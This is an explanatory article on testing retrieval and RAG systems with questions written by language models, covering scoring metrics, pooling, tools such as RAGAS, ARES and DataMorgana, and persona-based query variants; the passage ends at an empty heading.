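# Testing retrieval with questions written by language models

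## How a retrieval test works and where its questions come from

A retrieval system takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents from a collection. Examples include the search box on a company's help pages and the first stage of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes its answer from documents that a search has returned. Developers test such a system by running queries whose correct documents they already know and checking how high those documents rank. Many teams have no queries from real users, so they ask a language model to write synthetic queries. The model writes each one from a source document, which usually counts as the query's only correct result. An authentic query comes from a person with a need of their own, and researchers find such queries in logs, forums or surveys.

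The form of the test is much older than language models. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, define a test collection as a set of documents, a set of information needs, and a set of relevance judgments, which label the documents a system should retrieve for each need. A query is one way of wording a need. One person who wants a fishing licence might type three words and another a full question, and researchers call these alternative wordings query variants. Most collections keep only one wording per need. Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?*, point out that this helps limit the work of judging, since other wordings bring up other documents that someone has to read.

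### Sparse, dense and hybrid retrieval

Sparse retrieval ranks documents by the words they share with the query, usually with a formula called BM25, which gives more weight to rare shared words than to common ones. It works well when the searcher and the document use the same terms, but a searcher who types "bald spot" will miss a page that only uses "alopecia", a failure researchers call the lexical gap.

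Dense retrieval is meant to close that gap. A neural network turns every document, and then the query, into a long list of numbers called a vector. It is trained to give texts of similar meaning nearby vectors, and the system returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. A search for "bald spot" can then find a document that says "alopecia", but the system may give too little weight to a product code or a company name.

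Hybrid retrieval merges the two lists. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each document by adding up 1/(60 + rank) from each list. A document ranked third on both lists scores 2/63, or 0.0317. It ranks above a document that is first on one list and tenth on the other, which scores 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307.

Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, compared the methods on 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents. BM25 placed the correct document among its first five results for 64.4% of questions, dense retrieval for 58.7% and hybrid retrieval for 69.5%. Adding a reranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each candidate document, raised the hybrid figure to 81.6%.

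The wording of those questions probably contributed to BM25's lead over dense retrieval. Most of the original questions could not test retrieval, because a question about year-over-year revenue growth, for example, fits any company's report. The benchmark's makers therefore had a language model add the company's name, its sector and the year. In samples that experts checked, the share of questions that made sense without their document rose from 7.3% to 83.9%. The added details are also the kind of words that BM25 matches best.

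### Scoring a system

In this example, three systems each run the same three queries, and each query has one correct document. The query columns give the rank at which each system returned that document.

| System | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Hit@3 | MRR | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

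Hit@k is the share of queries for which a correct document appears among the first k results. System A returns a correct document in its first three results for two of the three queries, so its Hit@3 is 0.67. System B does so for all three queries, so its Hit@3 is 1.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is higher when the first correct document appears nearer the top of the results. Each query's score is one divided by the rank of its first correct document, and MRR is the average of these scores. For A that is (1 + 1/4 + 1)/3 = 0.75, and for B it is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.44.

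Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) can also handle several correct documents and graded labels, such as "essential" and "slightly useful". It divides each result's grade by log₂(rank + 1), adds up these values, and divides the sum by the largest sum that any ordering could reach. With a single correct document, the score is 1/log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third and 0.43 for fourth. System A therefore gets (1 + 0.43 + 1)/3 = 0.81. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) chose nDCG@10 for *BEIR*, a benchmark of 18 retrieval datasets, because it suits both yes-or-no and graded labels. The "@10" means that only the first ten results count.

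B scores higher on Hit@3, and A scores higher on the other two measures. Which system is better depends on how the results are used. If a RAG system passes the first three documents to a language model, B supplies the right one every time. A is better for a person who reads only the top result.

Kendall's tau, which compares two orderings of the same systems, is the usual measure of whether two sets of queries lead to the same ranking. Suppose a language model wrote the three queries above, and customers typed a second set. MRR ranks the systems A, B, C on the first set and B, A, C on the second. Of the three pairs of systems, two are in the same order in both rankings (A above C and B above C), and one, A and B, is reversed. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. It ranges from −1 for reversed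 rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Voorhees and colleagues warn that tau is coarse when there are few systems. With three systems and no ties, it can take only four values. They also note that small, meaningless differences in score can change the order of the systems. B and C differ by 0.01 on MRR, but swapping them would lower tau as much as swapping A and B, which differ by 0.31.

### Pooling and unjudged documents

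All of these scores depend on the labels, but labelling every document in a large collection for every information need is impractical. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, built the TREC-8 collection in 1999 with about 525,000 documents and 50 information needs. Judging every document for every need would have taken more than 26 million decisions. The organisers instead used pooling, which meant merging the top 100 documents for each need from each of 71 sets of results submitted by participants. Assessors judged only the documents in these pools, which still took 86,830 judgments.

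Any document outside the pool counts as not relevant, on the assumption that enough good and varied systems will together have found most of the relevant documents. A new system that finds others gets no credit for them. In the table above, suppose the pages B put first for queries 1 and 2 were good answers that no assessor had read, and that A had returned neither. Labelling them relevant would raise B's MRR from 0.44 to 0.78, above A's 0.75.

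Something close to this happened with TREC-COVID, a collection of research papers about the coronavirus. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors had never seen 14.4% of the top-ten results of a dense system called ANCE, against 6.4% for BM25. The team judged 980 missing query-document pairs themselves, without knowing which system had returned each document. With these judgments added, ANCE went from a near tie with BM25 to a clear lead. Its nDCG@10 rose from 0.654 to 0.735, while BM25's rose from 0.656 to 0.668.

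TREC-8 held up much better. Voorhees and colleagues ran five new systems on it, three of them neural, and had assessors judge 3,842 further documents that these and some older systems had returned. Only 158 were relevant, and the ranking of all 134 sets of results hardly changed (tau above 0.99). They attribute this to deep pools and the variety of the original systems, including several searches that people had refined by hand. So unjudged documents do limited harm when the pool is deep and varied. A synthetic query that comes with one source document has no pool. Nobody has judged any other document in the collection, so a system that returns a better answer than the source document loses points.

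### Why authentic queries are scarce

A team that has not launched its system has no log of user queries. Logs from other services seldom help, because commercial search engines hold the large ones, and these contain things that people would not want published. Logs also come without relevance judgments. One recent public set, Sim4IA 2025, takes 35 queries from the logs of CORE, a search service for research papers, and has no such judgments.

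Adding the labels is the expensive part. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, still call manual judging the main bottleneck in building large test collections. Writing test queries also costs money, and it requires people with the right knowledge. *Overview of WebCLEF 2006* (Balog, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2007) describes this problem in a contest in searching European government websites. The sites covered more than twenty languages, but the organisers had speakers to write new queries in only five of them.

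### Simulated queries before language models

Researchers were generating queries automatically well before language models could write sentences. *Automatic Construction of Known-Item Finding Test Beds* (Azzopardi and de Rijke, 2006) simulates a person searching for a document they have seen before. The program picks a document at random, picks a query length, and draws that many words from the document. To simulate a worse memory, it can be set to draw more of the words from the whole collection instead. Because the query is made for the chosen document, that document counts as the correct answer, and nobody has to judge relevance. Most synthetic tests today still use this shortcut.

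Researchers tried three ways of drawing words from a collection of about 170,000 emails to make queries. Favouring an email's most frequent words gave fairly natural queries, such as "web folder incompatible Henrik". Favouring words that were rare in the other emails could give queries no one would type, such as "element value 6a0700000010 691c0000000d". The third method drew evenly from all the words in the email.

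On real queries, three retrieval methods had MRRs of 0.47, 0.55 and 0.63. Queries made by drawing words evenly gave 0.28, 0.31 and 0.37, which kept the methods in the right order but made every score about two-fifths too low. Queries made from rare words gave 0.72, 0.67 and 0.74. The best method still came first, but the other two swapped places (a tau of 0.33), and the weakest method scored far higher than it did on real queries.

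Automatic queries of this kind did less well in a larger trial, WebCLEF 2006, which used 1,620 of them alongside 320 written by people. About one word in ten in the automatic queries was drawn at random to imitate faulty memory. For 803 of these queries, no participant found the target page in the first 50 results. The system rankings from the automatic and human-written sets agreed with a tau of only about 0.4, whereas rankings from two batches of human-written queries agreed at 0.88. Part of the gap may be because the automatic queries covered many languages that the human ones did not. Balog and colleagues concluded that automatic queries could not simply replace manual ones. A year later, *Building simulated queries for known-item topics* (Azzopardi, de Rijke and Balog, 2007) reported that better rules for choosing documents and words could produce queries comparable to real ones in six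 European languages.

Other researchers gave people an information need and had them write the query. Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2015) had argued in *User Variability and IR System Evaluation* that test collections remove the differences between users to make comparisons cheaper. The same group restored those differences in *UQV100* (2016). They wrote a backstory, a short description of a searcher's situation, for each of 100 needs from earlier TREC contests. In one, the reader has long dreamed of a fishing holiday in Maryland, thinks they may need a licence, and wonders how to get one. The wording relies on pronouns to avoid suggesting an obvious query. Crowd workers read the backstory without seeing any documents or search results, then typed the first query they would use.

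After the researchers removed careless workers, 263 people remained, who had written 10,835 queries, about 108 for each backstory. Each backstory still had an average of 58 different queries after the researchers corrected the spelling with Bing's service. The backstory about a fishing licence had 53. The most popular of these, "maryland fishing license", appeared 14 times, and others were full questions such as "is a fishing license needed in maryland".

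Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, labelled 550 pairs of these queries and found that 43% of the differences changed the meaning and not just the wording, for instance by making the request broader or moving to another aspect of it. The workers were also writing queries for someone else's need, so the queries are human-written but not authentic.

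The new wordings retrieved so many unjudged documents that Bailey and colleagues considered it unsafe to score them with the existing TREC labels, so they paid for 27,396 new judgments. A single BM25 system supplied the documents for the new pool, so the new labels suit comparisons between wordings but are worse than the old ones for comparing systems. Moffat (2016) later found in *Judgment Pool Effects Caused by Query Variations* that the number of wordings affects pool size as much as the number of systems does.

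### Four uses of a synthetic test

Whether simulated queries are good enough depends on what they are used for. In *Validating Search Query Simulations*, Kruff, Bernard and Schaer (2026) reviewed 24 papers that had checked simulated queries against real ones. Some checks tested whether the two kinds of query have similar words, lengths or structure. Others tested whether they give a system similar scores or put several systems in the same order. When they computed such measures on four datasets, the measures of similar wording and those of similar retrieval scores mostly fell into separate groups. Simulated queries can therefore resemble real ones in wording but produce different scores, or the reverse.

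Checking that documents can be found is the least demanding use of synthetic queries. If a question written from a page doesn't retrieve that page, the index or the retrieval method may have a fault, even if a customer would be unlikely to phrase the question that way. Using them to rank systems is more demanding because the better system has to score higher, although the scores themselves may be wrong. The evenly drawn queries of 2006 ranked three methods correctly.

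They would have failed at predicting accuracy in use, which requires the score itself to be right. A team deciding whether to launch would have seen a score of 0.37 for a method that reached 0.63 on real queries. Describing user behaviour means learning from the queries what people ask, how they word it and how many mistakes they make. This requires the queries to resemble real ones, which a retrieval score cannot show.

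## Generating test questions from documents

Current tools start from a document and count it as the right answer to the query they generate, as did the 2006 programs that made queries by drawing words from a document. A language model now writes the query, so the query can be a full question in words that don't appear in the document.

### From a passage to a score

Usually, a program samples a passage from the collection and prompts a language model to write a question that the passage answers. The program stores the question with a pointer to the passage, which becomes the source document. A filter removes questions that look faulty. The retriever then searches the collection for each remaining question, and the program checks how high the source document ranks in the results.

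Suppose a city's website has this page:

> Zone C residents can buy visitor parking permits in books of ten. Each permit covers one car for 24 hours. The city refunds unopened books within 90 days of purchase.

A language model might write any of the following questions from it. The example is fictional, including the ranks.

| Question | Rank of the source page | Result at Hit@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Can I get my money back for Zone C guest parking permits I didn't need? | 2 | Hit |
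| Within how many days of purchase does the city refund unopened books of Zone C visitor parking permits? | 1 | Hit |
| How many come in a book? | 60 | Miss |
| How long does a visitor parking permit last? | 5 | Miss |

The question about getting money back is good because someone who has never seen the page can understand it, it names the zone, and it uses some everyday words that aren't on the page. The question about unopened books takes nearly all its words from the page, so even a weak retriever will find the source. "How many come in a book?" makes no sense without the page, so the retriever returns pages about the public library, which is a reasonable result.

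A resident might well ask how long a visitor permit lasts. But the pages for Zones A, B and D and the parking FAQ all give the same answer as the page used to write the question. They also rank above that page, so the test counts a miss even though the search found a correct answer.

Hit@3 for the four questions is 50%. If the developer deletes the question about the book and accepts any page that correctly says how long a permit lasts, Hit@3 rises to 100%, although the retriever has not changed.

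Many teams filter the questions with a second prompt. The prompt in *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2025) rejects vague questions and any that contain phrases such as "according to the text". It would probably remove "How many come in a book?" but keep the other three, because they are clear and the passage supports their answers. A filter has to compare the question's words with the page's to catch copied wording, and search the rest of the collection to catch questions with several correct documents.

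Some filters check much less. Saad, Borrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, generated questions from 300 passages in company sustainability reports. They kept the 284 pairs in which the question and the answer each had more than ten characters, a test that all four parking questions would pass.

### RAGAS and ARES

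Current practice grew out of two frameworks from 2023. One is RAGAS, an open-source library by Es and colleagues that uses a language model to judge the output of a RAG system. Two of its measures concern retrieval. Context precision is the share of the retrieved text that is useful, and context recall is the share of the needed information that the retriever found. Other measures assess whether the answer is supported by the retrieved text and whether it addresses the question.

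RAGAS can also write the test questions. According to *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), RAGAS first builds a graph of the collection and then generates questions of set types. Some questions need one passage and others need several. The developer can also add personas, such as a senior or a junior user.

A judging model adds its own noise. Saad and colleagues used RAGAS to compare seven language models that all received the same retrieved passage for each question. One retrieval score still ranged from 0.83 to 0.88 across the seven models, which the team attributes to the judge.

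*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) trains three small judging models on questions and answers that a language model wrote from passages. The judges rate whether the retrieved passage is relevant, whether the answer is faithful to it, and whether the answer fits the question. ARES also needs about 150 examples labelled by people. It uses them to estimate how often the judges are wrong, then corrects the system's score and gives a confidence interval.

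### Round-trip filtering

Before training its judges, ARES discards every question for which a retriever does not rank the source passage first. This method, called round-trip filtering, began in question answering, where a second model had to recover the original answer from the generated question. *Promptagator* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to retrieval by training a retriever on all the generated questions, then keeping only those for which the retriever returned the source passage among its top results. Retrievers trained on the filtered questions performed much better.

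Both teams were producing training data, where losing some good questions does little harm. In a test set, the filter can determine which retriever scores higher. Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions. Retriever A finds the source document for 800 of them, retriever B for 780, and both for 700.

| Questions kept | Number | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 80.0% | 78.0% |
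| Those A finds | 800 | 100% | 87.5% |
| Those B finds | 780 | 89.7% | 100% |
| Those A or B finds | 880 | 90.9% | 88.6% |

Filtering with retriever A removes the 80 questions that only B could answer and keeps the 100 that only A could answer. This increases A's lead from 2 points to 12.5, while filtering with B puts B ahead. Keeping every question that either retriever finds is fair between the two, but it raises both scores. It also removes the 120 questions whose sources neither found, so a third retriever that could find some of those sources would get no credit.

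Some of those 120 questions may be as bad as "How many come in a book?", while others may be good questions that use different words from the document, and the filter cannot tell them apart. *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* (Shakeri, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection to the original method, which may drop good questions that are hard for the filtering model. The filter also makes a test useless for checking that documents can be found, because it deletes the questions whose documents the retriever missed.

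*It's All Relative!* (2023) describes an alternative that needs no retriever. A language model reads the question and its source document and predicts whether the document is relevant. This method does not directly favour a particular retriever, but it cannot detect other documents that also answer the question.

### DataMorgana

When a developer uses the same prompt for every passage, the questions are much alike. Filice, Karnin and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana*, tried this on 147 research papers about coronaviruses. Most of the questions were long, specific and full of technical terms, and 16% opened with one of just three grammatical patterns. Their tool, DataMorgana, changes the prompt each time.

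The developer first writes a configuration file that describes the expected questions and users. It groups categories into sets, and each generated question receives one category from every set. The general-purpose configuration has five sets:

| Set | Categories |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Short fact; open-ended |
| Premise | Direct; begins with something about the user |
| Phrasing | Short natural question; long natural question; short keyword search; long keyword search |
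| Wording | Close to the document; far from the document |
| User expertise | Expert; novice |

The five sets of categories allow 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations. Each category has a probability and a plain-language description. For every question, the program samples a document, draws one category from each set, and copies their descriptions into the prompt. If novices have a probability of 0.5, short keyword searches 0.25 and distant wording 0.5, about one question in 16 will combine all three. For the parking page, such a question might be "guest parking pass money back".

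The rest of the prompt explains that the user has not seen the document and that the question must make sense without it. In the first version of the tool, the model wrote three candidate questions at a time. A filter then checked that they followed the instructions and that the document supported their answers. That version did not check whether the categories were compatible, so the model could be told to write a question from a novice who uses the document's own terminology. The category probabilities should match the expected traffic, but a team without a query log has to guess them.

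Filice and colleagues compared DataMorgana with plain prompting and two other generators, Know Your RAG and DeepEval, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all four. In the table, repetition is the share of questions containing a run of four words that also appears in another question. Similarity is how close two questions' vectors are on average. Lower values of either mean more variety.

| Source of questions | Repetition, coronavirus papers | Similarity, coronavirus papers | Repetition, Wikipedia | Similarity, Wikipedia |
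|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.920 | 0.301 | 0.533 | 0.068 |
| Know Your RAG | 0.613 | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.074 |
| DeepEval | 0.644 | 0.251 | 0.371 | 0.067 |
| DataMorgana | 0.372 | 0.249 | 0.140 | 0.052 |
| People | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.357 | 0.016 |

DataMorgana produced the most varied questions of the four generators on these measures. Nearly all of the gain came from the question categories. Removing them raised repetition on the coronavirus papers to 0.908, while removing the user categories raised it only to 0.401.

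More varied questions are not necessarily more realistic. The human questions about Wikipedia, which came from search engine users, repeated phrases more than twice as often as DataMorgana's but varied more in meaning. Technical vocabulary also raises diversity scores. A set of questions from simulated experts scored higher than one from simulated non-experts on every measure.

In their later paper, Filice and colleagues also found that source passages answered the more varied questions less well. They had Claude rate how well each passage answered its question, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a government agency's public information, DataMorgana's questions averaged 0.82 and those from plain prompting averaged 0.96. When a document does not answer the question generated from it, the test penalises a retriever for correctly ranking that document low.

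### The LiveRAG challenge

DataMorgana supplied the questions for LiveRAG, a contest at the SIGIR 2025 conference on information retrieval. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *SIGIR 2025*, report that 25 teams took part on 12 May 2025. Each team had two hours to answer 500 questions from a collection of about 15 million web documents. All teams had to use the same language model to write the answers, which put the emphasis on retrieval and prompting. The teams worked in two sessions that shared 105 questions, making 895 different questions in all.

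The organisers scored the answers, not the rank of the source documents. Another language model broke each reference answer into claims and checked how many the team's answer contained. Every team scored higher on correctness than the shared model did without retrieval.

Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) later published the questions with their answers and source documents in *LiveRAG*. The configuration had eight sets of categories, including politeness, spelling mistakes and four kinds of user. These allow 8,064 combinations, about nine for every question, so the benchmark can be used to compare single categories but hardly ever full combinations. Even between single categories, most differences in average difficulty were not statistically significant.

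To choose source documents, the organisers had a language model list topics and subtopics suitable for a question-answering system, then searched the collection for documents on each. The model rated those documents for qualities including factual content, interest and credibility, and the organisers dropped the ones that scored badly. The topics therefore reflect a language model's predictions of what people might ask about, and a page that the topic search missed could not be the starting point for a question.

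Teams also used DataMorgana to prepare. *RAGtifier* (2025) compared the contest's sparse and dense indexes on generated questions, and chose the dense one because it was faster and returned the source documents more often. *UiS-IAI@LiveRAG* (2025) was more cautious. It used 100 DataMorgana questions to evaluate its answers, but tested its query rewriting on 301 queries from a TREC collection. DataMorgana marks at most two passages per question as correct, while the TREC collection labels many passages per query.

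### How finely to divide the questions

A developer setting up such a tool has to decide how many categories to use. Fine categories can expose weaknesses that broad ones hide, but they need more questions. In *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with 5,872 questions generated by DataMorgana. They divided the questions by complexity, by type of answer, and by how closely the wording followed the document, using two, four or eight categories for each. A RAG system with BM25 retrieval answered the questions.

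They measured how similar the system's answer to each question was to the reference answer, averaged these scores within each category, and took the standard deviation of the averages. The standard deviation is larger when the system's performance varies more between categories.

| Division | 2 categories | 4 categories | 8 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| Type of answer | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
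| Closeness of wording | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.031 |

Dividing the questions by complexity separated the results best with eight categories, while the other two divisions worked best with four. The evidence for eight is weak, though. The smallest fine category had only 38 questions, so some of the spread is probably chance. Two annotators who assigned 60 questions to fine categories also agreed on the category or its parent only 29% of the time.

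The clearest result came from a separate set of 1,000 questions that combined each type of wording with each level of complexity. The measure was mean average precision, which equals MRR when each question has one correct document.

| Wording | Simple questions | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the document | 0.547 | 0.566 |
| Far from the document | 0.237 | 0.164 |

Wording questions less like the document cut the retrieval score by more than half, regardless of their complexity. A developer could therefore get very different scores for the same system by changing the probability of the "close to the document" category. The drop would probably be smaller with dense retrieval, but Fensore and colleagues tested only BM25.

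### A deployed case at CERN

ATLAS, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, has about 6,000 members, and its documentation is scattered over many systems. Its RAG assistant, chATLAS, has been in continuous use since April 2024 and searches more than 30,000 documents. The paper *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tests the assistant.

The main retrieval study uses three sources. For two of them, an internal wiki and a set of newer documentation sites, a language model reads a passage and writes a question and answer in the role of an early-career student, an experienced analyst or a domain expert. Automatic checks confirm that the question is relevant, that the passage answers it and that the answer is correct, and the team inspects samples by hand. The third source is ATLAS Talk, a forum where members ask each other for help. The team uses real questions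 from threads marked as solved, after a language model has removed incomplete or poor examples.

Each source supplies 1,000 question-and-answer pairs for testing, 400 for validation and 4,000 for training the model that turns text into vectors. Training raised the retrieval scores on all three sources. The same method produced the training and test questions, so part of the gain on the synthetic tests may come from learning the generating model's style. The training and test sets share no questions, but some questions in each may come from the same page. A snapshot from late 2025 had 4,450 wiki pages, fewer than the 5,400 wiki questions, so some pages probably supplied more than one. But training on one source also improved retrieval on the others, including the forum, so the model must have learned something more general.

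The team used the benchmark to make several design choices. Switching from a simple method of merging sparse and dense results to reciprocal rank fusion raised a score that rewards ranking source documents highly from about 50% to 65%. A reranker raised the score to about 71%, but the team decided the reranker was too slow for interactive use.

Egan and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic questions do not fully reproduce the range and ambiguity of real queries, or their need for information from several documents. The forum questions only partly make up for this, because the filters remove unresolved and badly written ones. The team also published a selection of queries from the system's log, including bare keywords such as "EMPFlow", long pasted error messages, and a question about how many ATLAS Weeks there have been, which requires counting events in a calendar.

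In assistant mode, the deployed system also uses a small language model to correct spelling and rewrite follow-up questions so that they make sense alone before it searches. Search mode, which about a third of logged queries used, skips this step. A misspelled query can therefore give different results in the two modes, and a test that runs queries directly through the retriever is closer to search mode.

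### What the procedure decides in advance

Every question comes from a document, so each should have an answer in the collection. The test therefore cannot show what a system does when the collection has no answer, as with the question about ATLAS Weeks. Unanswerable questions are difficult to add. Filice and colleagues left them out of their comparison because they could not guarantee that no document in a large collection would answer such a question.

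The mix of topics in the test questions depends on how the test samples documents, and it can differ from the mix in users' queries. Suppose that 1% of a company's help pages concern passwords but 40% of its customers' queries do, and that its retriever finds the right page for 50% of password questions and 90% of all others. A test that samples pages evenly would score the retriever at 89.6%, but customers would get the right page only 74% of the time. Sampling passages instead of pages shifts the mix toward long documents, because they contain more passages.

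Retrieving a different document that also answers the question counts as an error, and this happens more often in collections that repeat the same facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for repeated facts in an existing benchmark of long documents, though its questions were not generated by this procedure. In their main sample, 19.5% of questions had an answer that also appeared outside the labelled location. Across all the questions they examined, the figure was 54% for financial reports and 4% for tutorial slides. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), which presents a code-search benchmark, reports a manual check of 50 queries, five of which had several relevant results.

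Yuan and colleagues then scored four retrievers on the 46 questions whose answers also appeared on another page. When they counted those other pages as correct too, the share of questions with a correct page in first place rose by 13 to 24 points. BM25 went from 19.6% to 43.5%, and the best system, which searches images of the pages, went from 43.5% to 56.5%. Accepting only one page per question had made the gap between the two look almost twice as large as it was. Over all 208 questions, accepting only one page lowered scores by only 3 to 5 points.

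The errors matter most when a retriever is already good, because false misses then make up a larger share of its recorded misses. For *REAL-MM-RAG* (2025), annotators checked samples of 50 cases in which a retriever's top-ranked page was marked wrong. On two existing benchmarks, 87% and 78% of those pages did answer the question. If a retriever scores 80% and 78% of its misses are false, its true score is 95.6%.

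The obvious remedy is to label more passages, which a language model can do. *MATRI* (2026) describes a test for a maternal health assistant in which a model writes a question from several related passages. A retriever then searches for further candidates, and a model labels each one as answering the question, merely related or irrelevant. The 100 questions average 6.5 correct passages each. The team then checked passages that its strongest retrieval system had ranked in the top ten but that lacked the "answers the question" label, and found that only 5% answered the question. However, the candidates all came from one retriever, so a very different system could still lose points for finding good passages that were never labelled.

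## Persona prompts and simulated experts

A persona prompt is an instruction to a language model to write as a particular kind of user, such as a novice or a specialist. DataMorgana and the chATLAS team both use personas to vary their questions. A developer who does the same may then report separate retrieval scores for experts and novices, assuming that real experts and novices would type queries similar to the ones the model wrote for them.

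A persona prompt can change a query in three ways, each with a different effect on the test. Suppose the original query is "how much magnolia bark to take for anxiety".

| What changes | Example | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | magnolia bark dosage for anxiety | The same documents are correct, so a change in score shows how sensitive the retriever is to wording |
| The question | research studies on magnolia bark extract use for anxiety mitigation | A page about dosage may no longer be correct, so the old labels may be wrong |
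| The asker's knowledge | honokiol dosage for anxiety | The query names a compound in the bark that the asker might learn about only from the search results |

A language model acting as a scientist wrote the query about research studies. The other two rewordings are invented. Most persona prompts do not specify which of the three the model may change, but some simulators treat style and knowledge as separate settings. *KnowSim* (2026) uses one such simulator for comparison, with a profile that covers how the user communicates and what they know when a conversation starts.

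### Queries written for described users

The magnolia bark query comes from the most detailed test of personas in search. In *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025) took 129 queries from two years of a TREC contest where systems searched 138 million web passages. They had GPT-4 rewrite each query using three methods.

| Method | What the model receives | Profiles |
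|---|---|---|
| Individual persona | A short biography covering age, education, first language and preferred way of searching | Six, including Emily the scientist and Noah the curious child |
| User group | One trait | Child, senior, native speaker, non-native speaker, novice, expert, mobile user, voice user |
| Text transformation | An edit, with no user | Paraphrase, change the word order, switch between keywords and natural language, misspell |

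Personas combine several traits, so if the Noah persona's queries score badly, it is unclear whether his age or his way of searching is responsible. The user groups isolate one trait at a time. The text transformations show how much the score changes when the wording changes without a simulated user.

GPT-4 was prompted to write three web searches that kept the meaning of the original query and that the described user would be likely to type. It also produced neutral rewrites without a profile, to separate the effect of the profile from the effect of the rewriting itself. This gave about 7,000 queries. Here are some of them for one original query, with their nDCG@10 on BM25 and on the dense system ANCE.

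| Query | Profile | BM25 | ANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do if antibiotics cause nausea | None (original) | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Coping strategies for nausea resulting from antibiotic use | Emily the scientist | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up? | Noah the curious child | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Please find solutions for dealing with nausea caused by antibiotic medication | Voice user | 0.26 | 0.63 |

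With Emily's wording, BM25 returned nothing useful in its first ten results, while ANCE's first ten improved. Whether a claim such as "the system works well for scientists" was true would therefore depend on which retriever the developer had chosen.

The team then had two native English speakers check a 10% sample of the rewrites, about 38 queries per profile. They judged whether each query kept the original's meaning and whether the described user was likely to have written it. A query passed only if both speakers approved it.

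| Profile | Same meaning | Fits the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Emily the scientist | 97% | 87% |
| Noah the curious child | 92% | 73% |
| Priya | 97% | 55% |
| Child | 67% | 74% |
| Novice | 84% | 70% |
| Expert | 72% | 79% |
| Mobile user | 92% | 95% |
| Voice user | 97% | 100% |

The profile test was lenient. For the personas, each annotator chose between the correct persona, another persona and "equally likely", and "equally likely" counted as correct. Two annotators guessing at random would both be counted correct on 44% of the queries, so Priya's 55% pass rate is not much better than chance. The annotators disagreed on most of Priya's failures, and both picked the wrong persona for only 8% of the queries. The voice and mobile profiles did best, probably because full sentences and bare keywords are easy to recognise.

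The expert profile's 72% for meaning is more of a problem. For more than a quarter of the sampled queries, at least one of the two annotators did not accept that the expert query had the same meaning as the original. Some of these queries had added detail, and others were new questions, as when a request for a dose became a request for studies. Alaofi and colleagues see some of these changes as a strength. With a journalist persona, "was Friedrich Nietzsche an atheist" became a search for Nietzsche's own writings on the subject, which a journalist might well want. But a page that answers the original question with a plain yes or no may be useless to someone looking for those writings.

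In earlier interviews, Chinese and Hungarian speakers said they used simpler or shorter queries when they searched in English. But the queries GPT-4 wrote for non-native personas were no easier to read than those it wrote for a native speaker.

Alaofi and colleagues acknowledge that their check shows whether assessors find a profile believable, not whether real users of that kind would write the queries. A model's queries for a retired nurse can reflect the same stereotype that the assessor holds. They also point out that organisers of ordinary test collections seldom check whether their own queries represent a wider population.

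### What the profiles did to scores and rankings

The team ran all the queries on 15 retrieval systems. Between 41% and 48% of the top-ten results had no relevance label, so GPT-4o labelled 146,000 query-passage pairs. The team first showed GPT-4o the original queries, but this favoured the results that systems returned for those queries, so the team wrote backstories and had GPT-4o judge passages against those instead. GPT-4o agreed with TREC's assessors about as well as human assessors agreed with each other in earlier studies.

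On the 2022 queries, the expert, native-speaker, senior and mobile profiles scored significantly higher than the original queries, and the novice, non-native and child profiles scored significantly lower. The child profile scored lowest, but the researchers had instructed GPT-4 in the profile's description to include spelling mistakes. Its score therefore shows the effect of those mistakes, and only children's own queries could show whether children make them as often. On the 2021 queries, most systems did best with the originals. The researchers suspect this is because the contest's collection included passages that Bing had returned for the originals.

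Changing the profile moderately altered the ranking of the systems. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two profiles averaged 0.69 to 0.77, depending on the method and the year. But when two systems swapped places, the difference between their scores was essentially never significant under both profiles. These personas are therefore more useful for measuring how far scores fall when the wording changes than for choosing among the 15 systems.

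### Telling a model what it does not know

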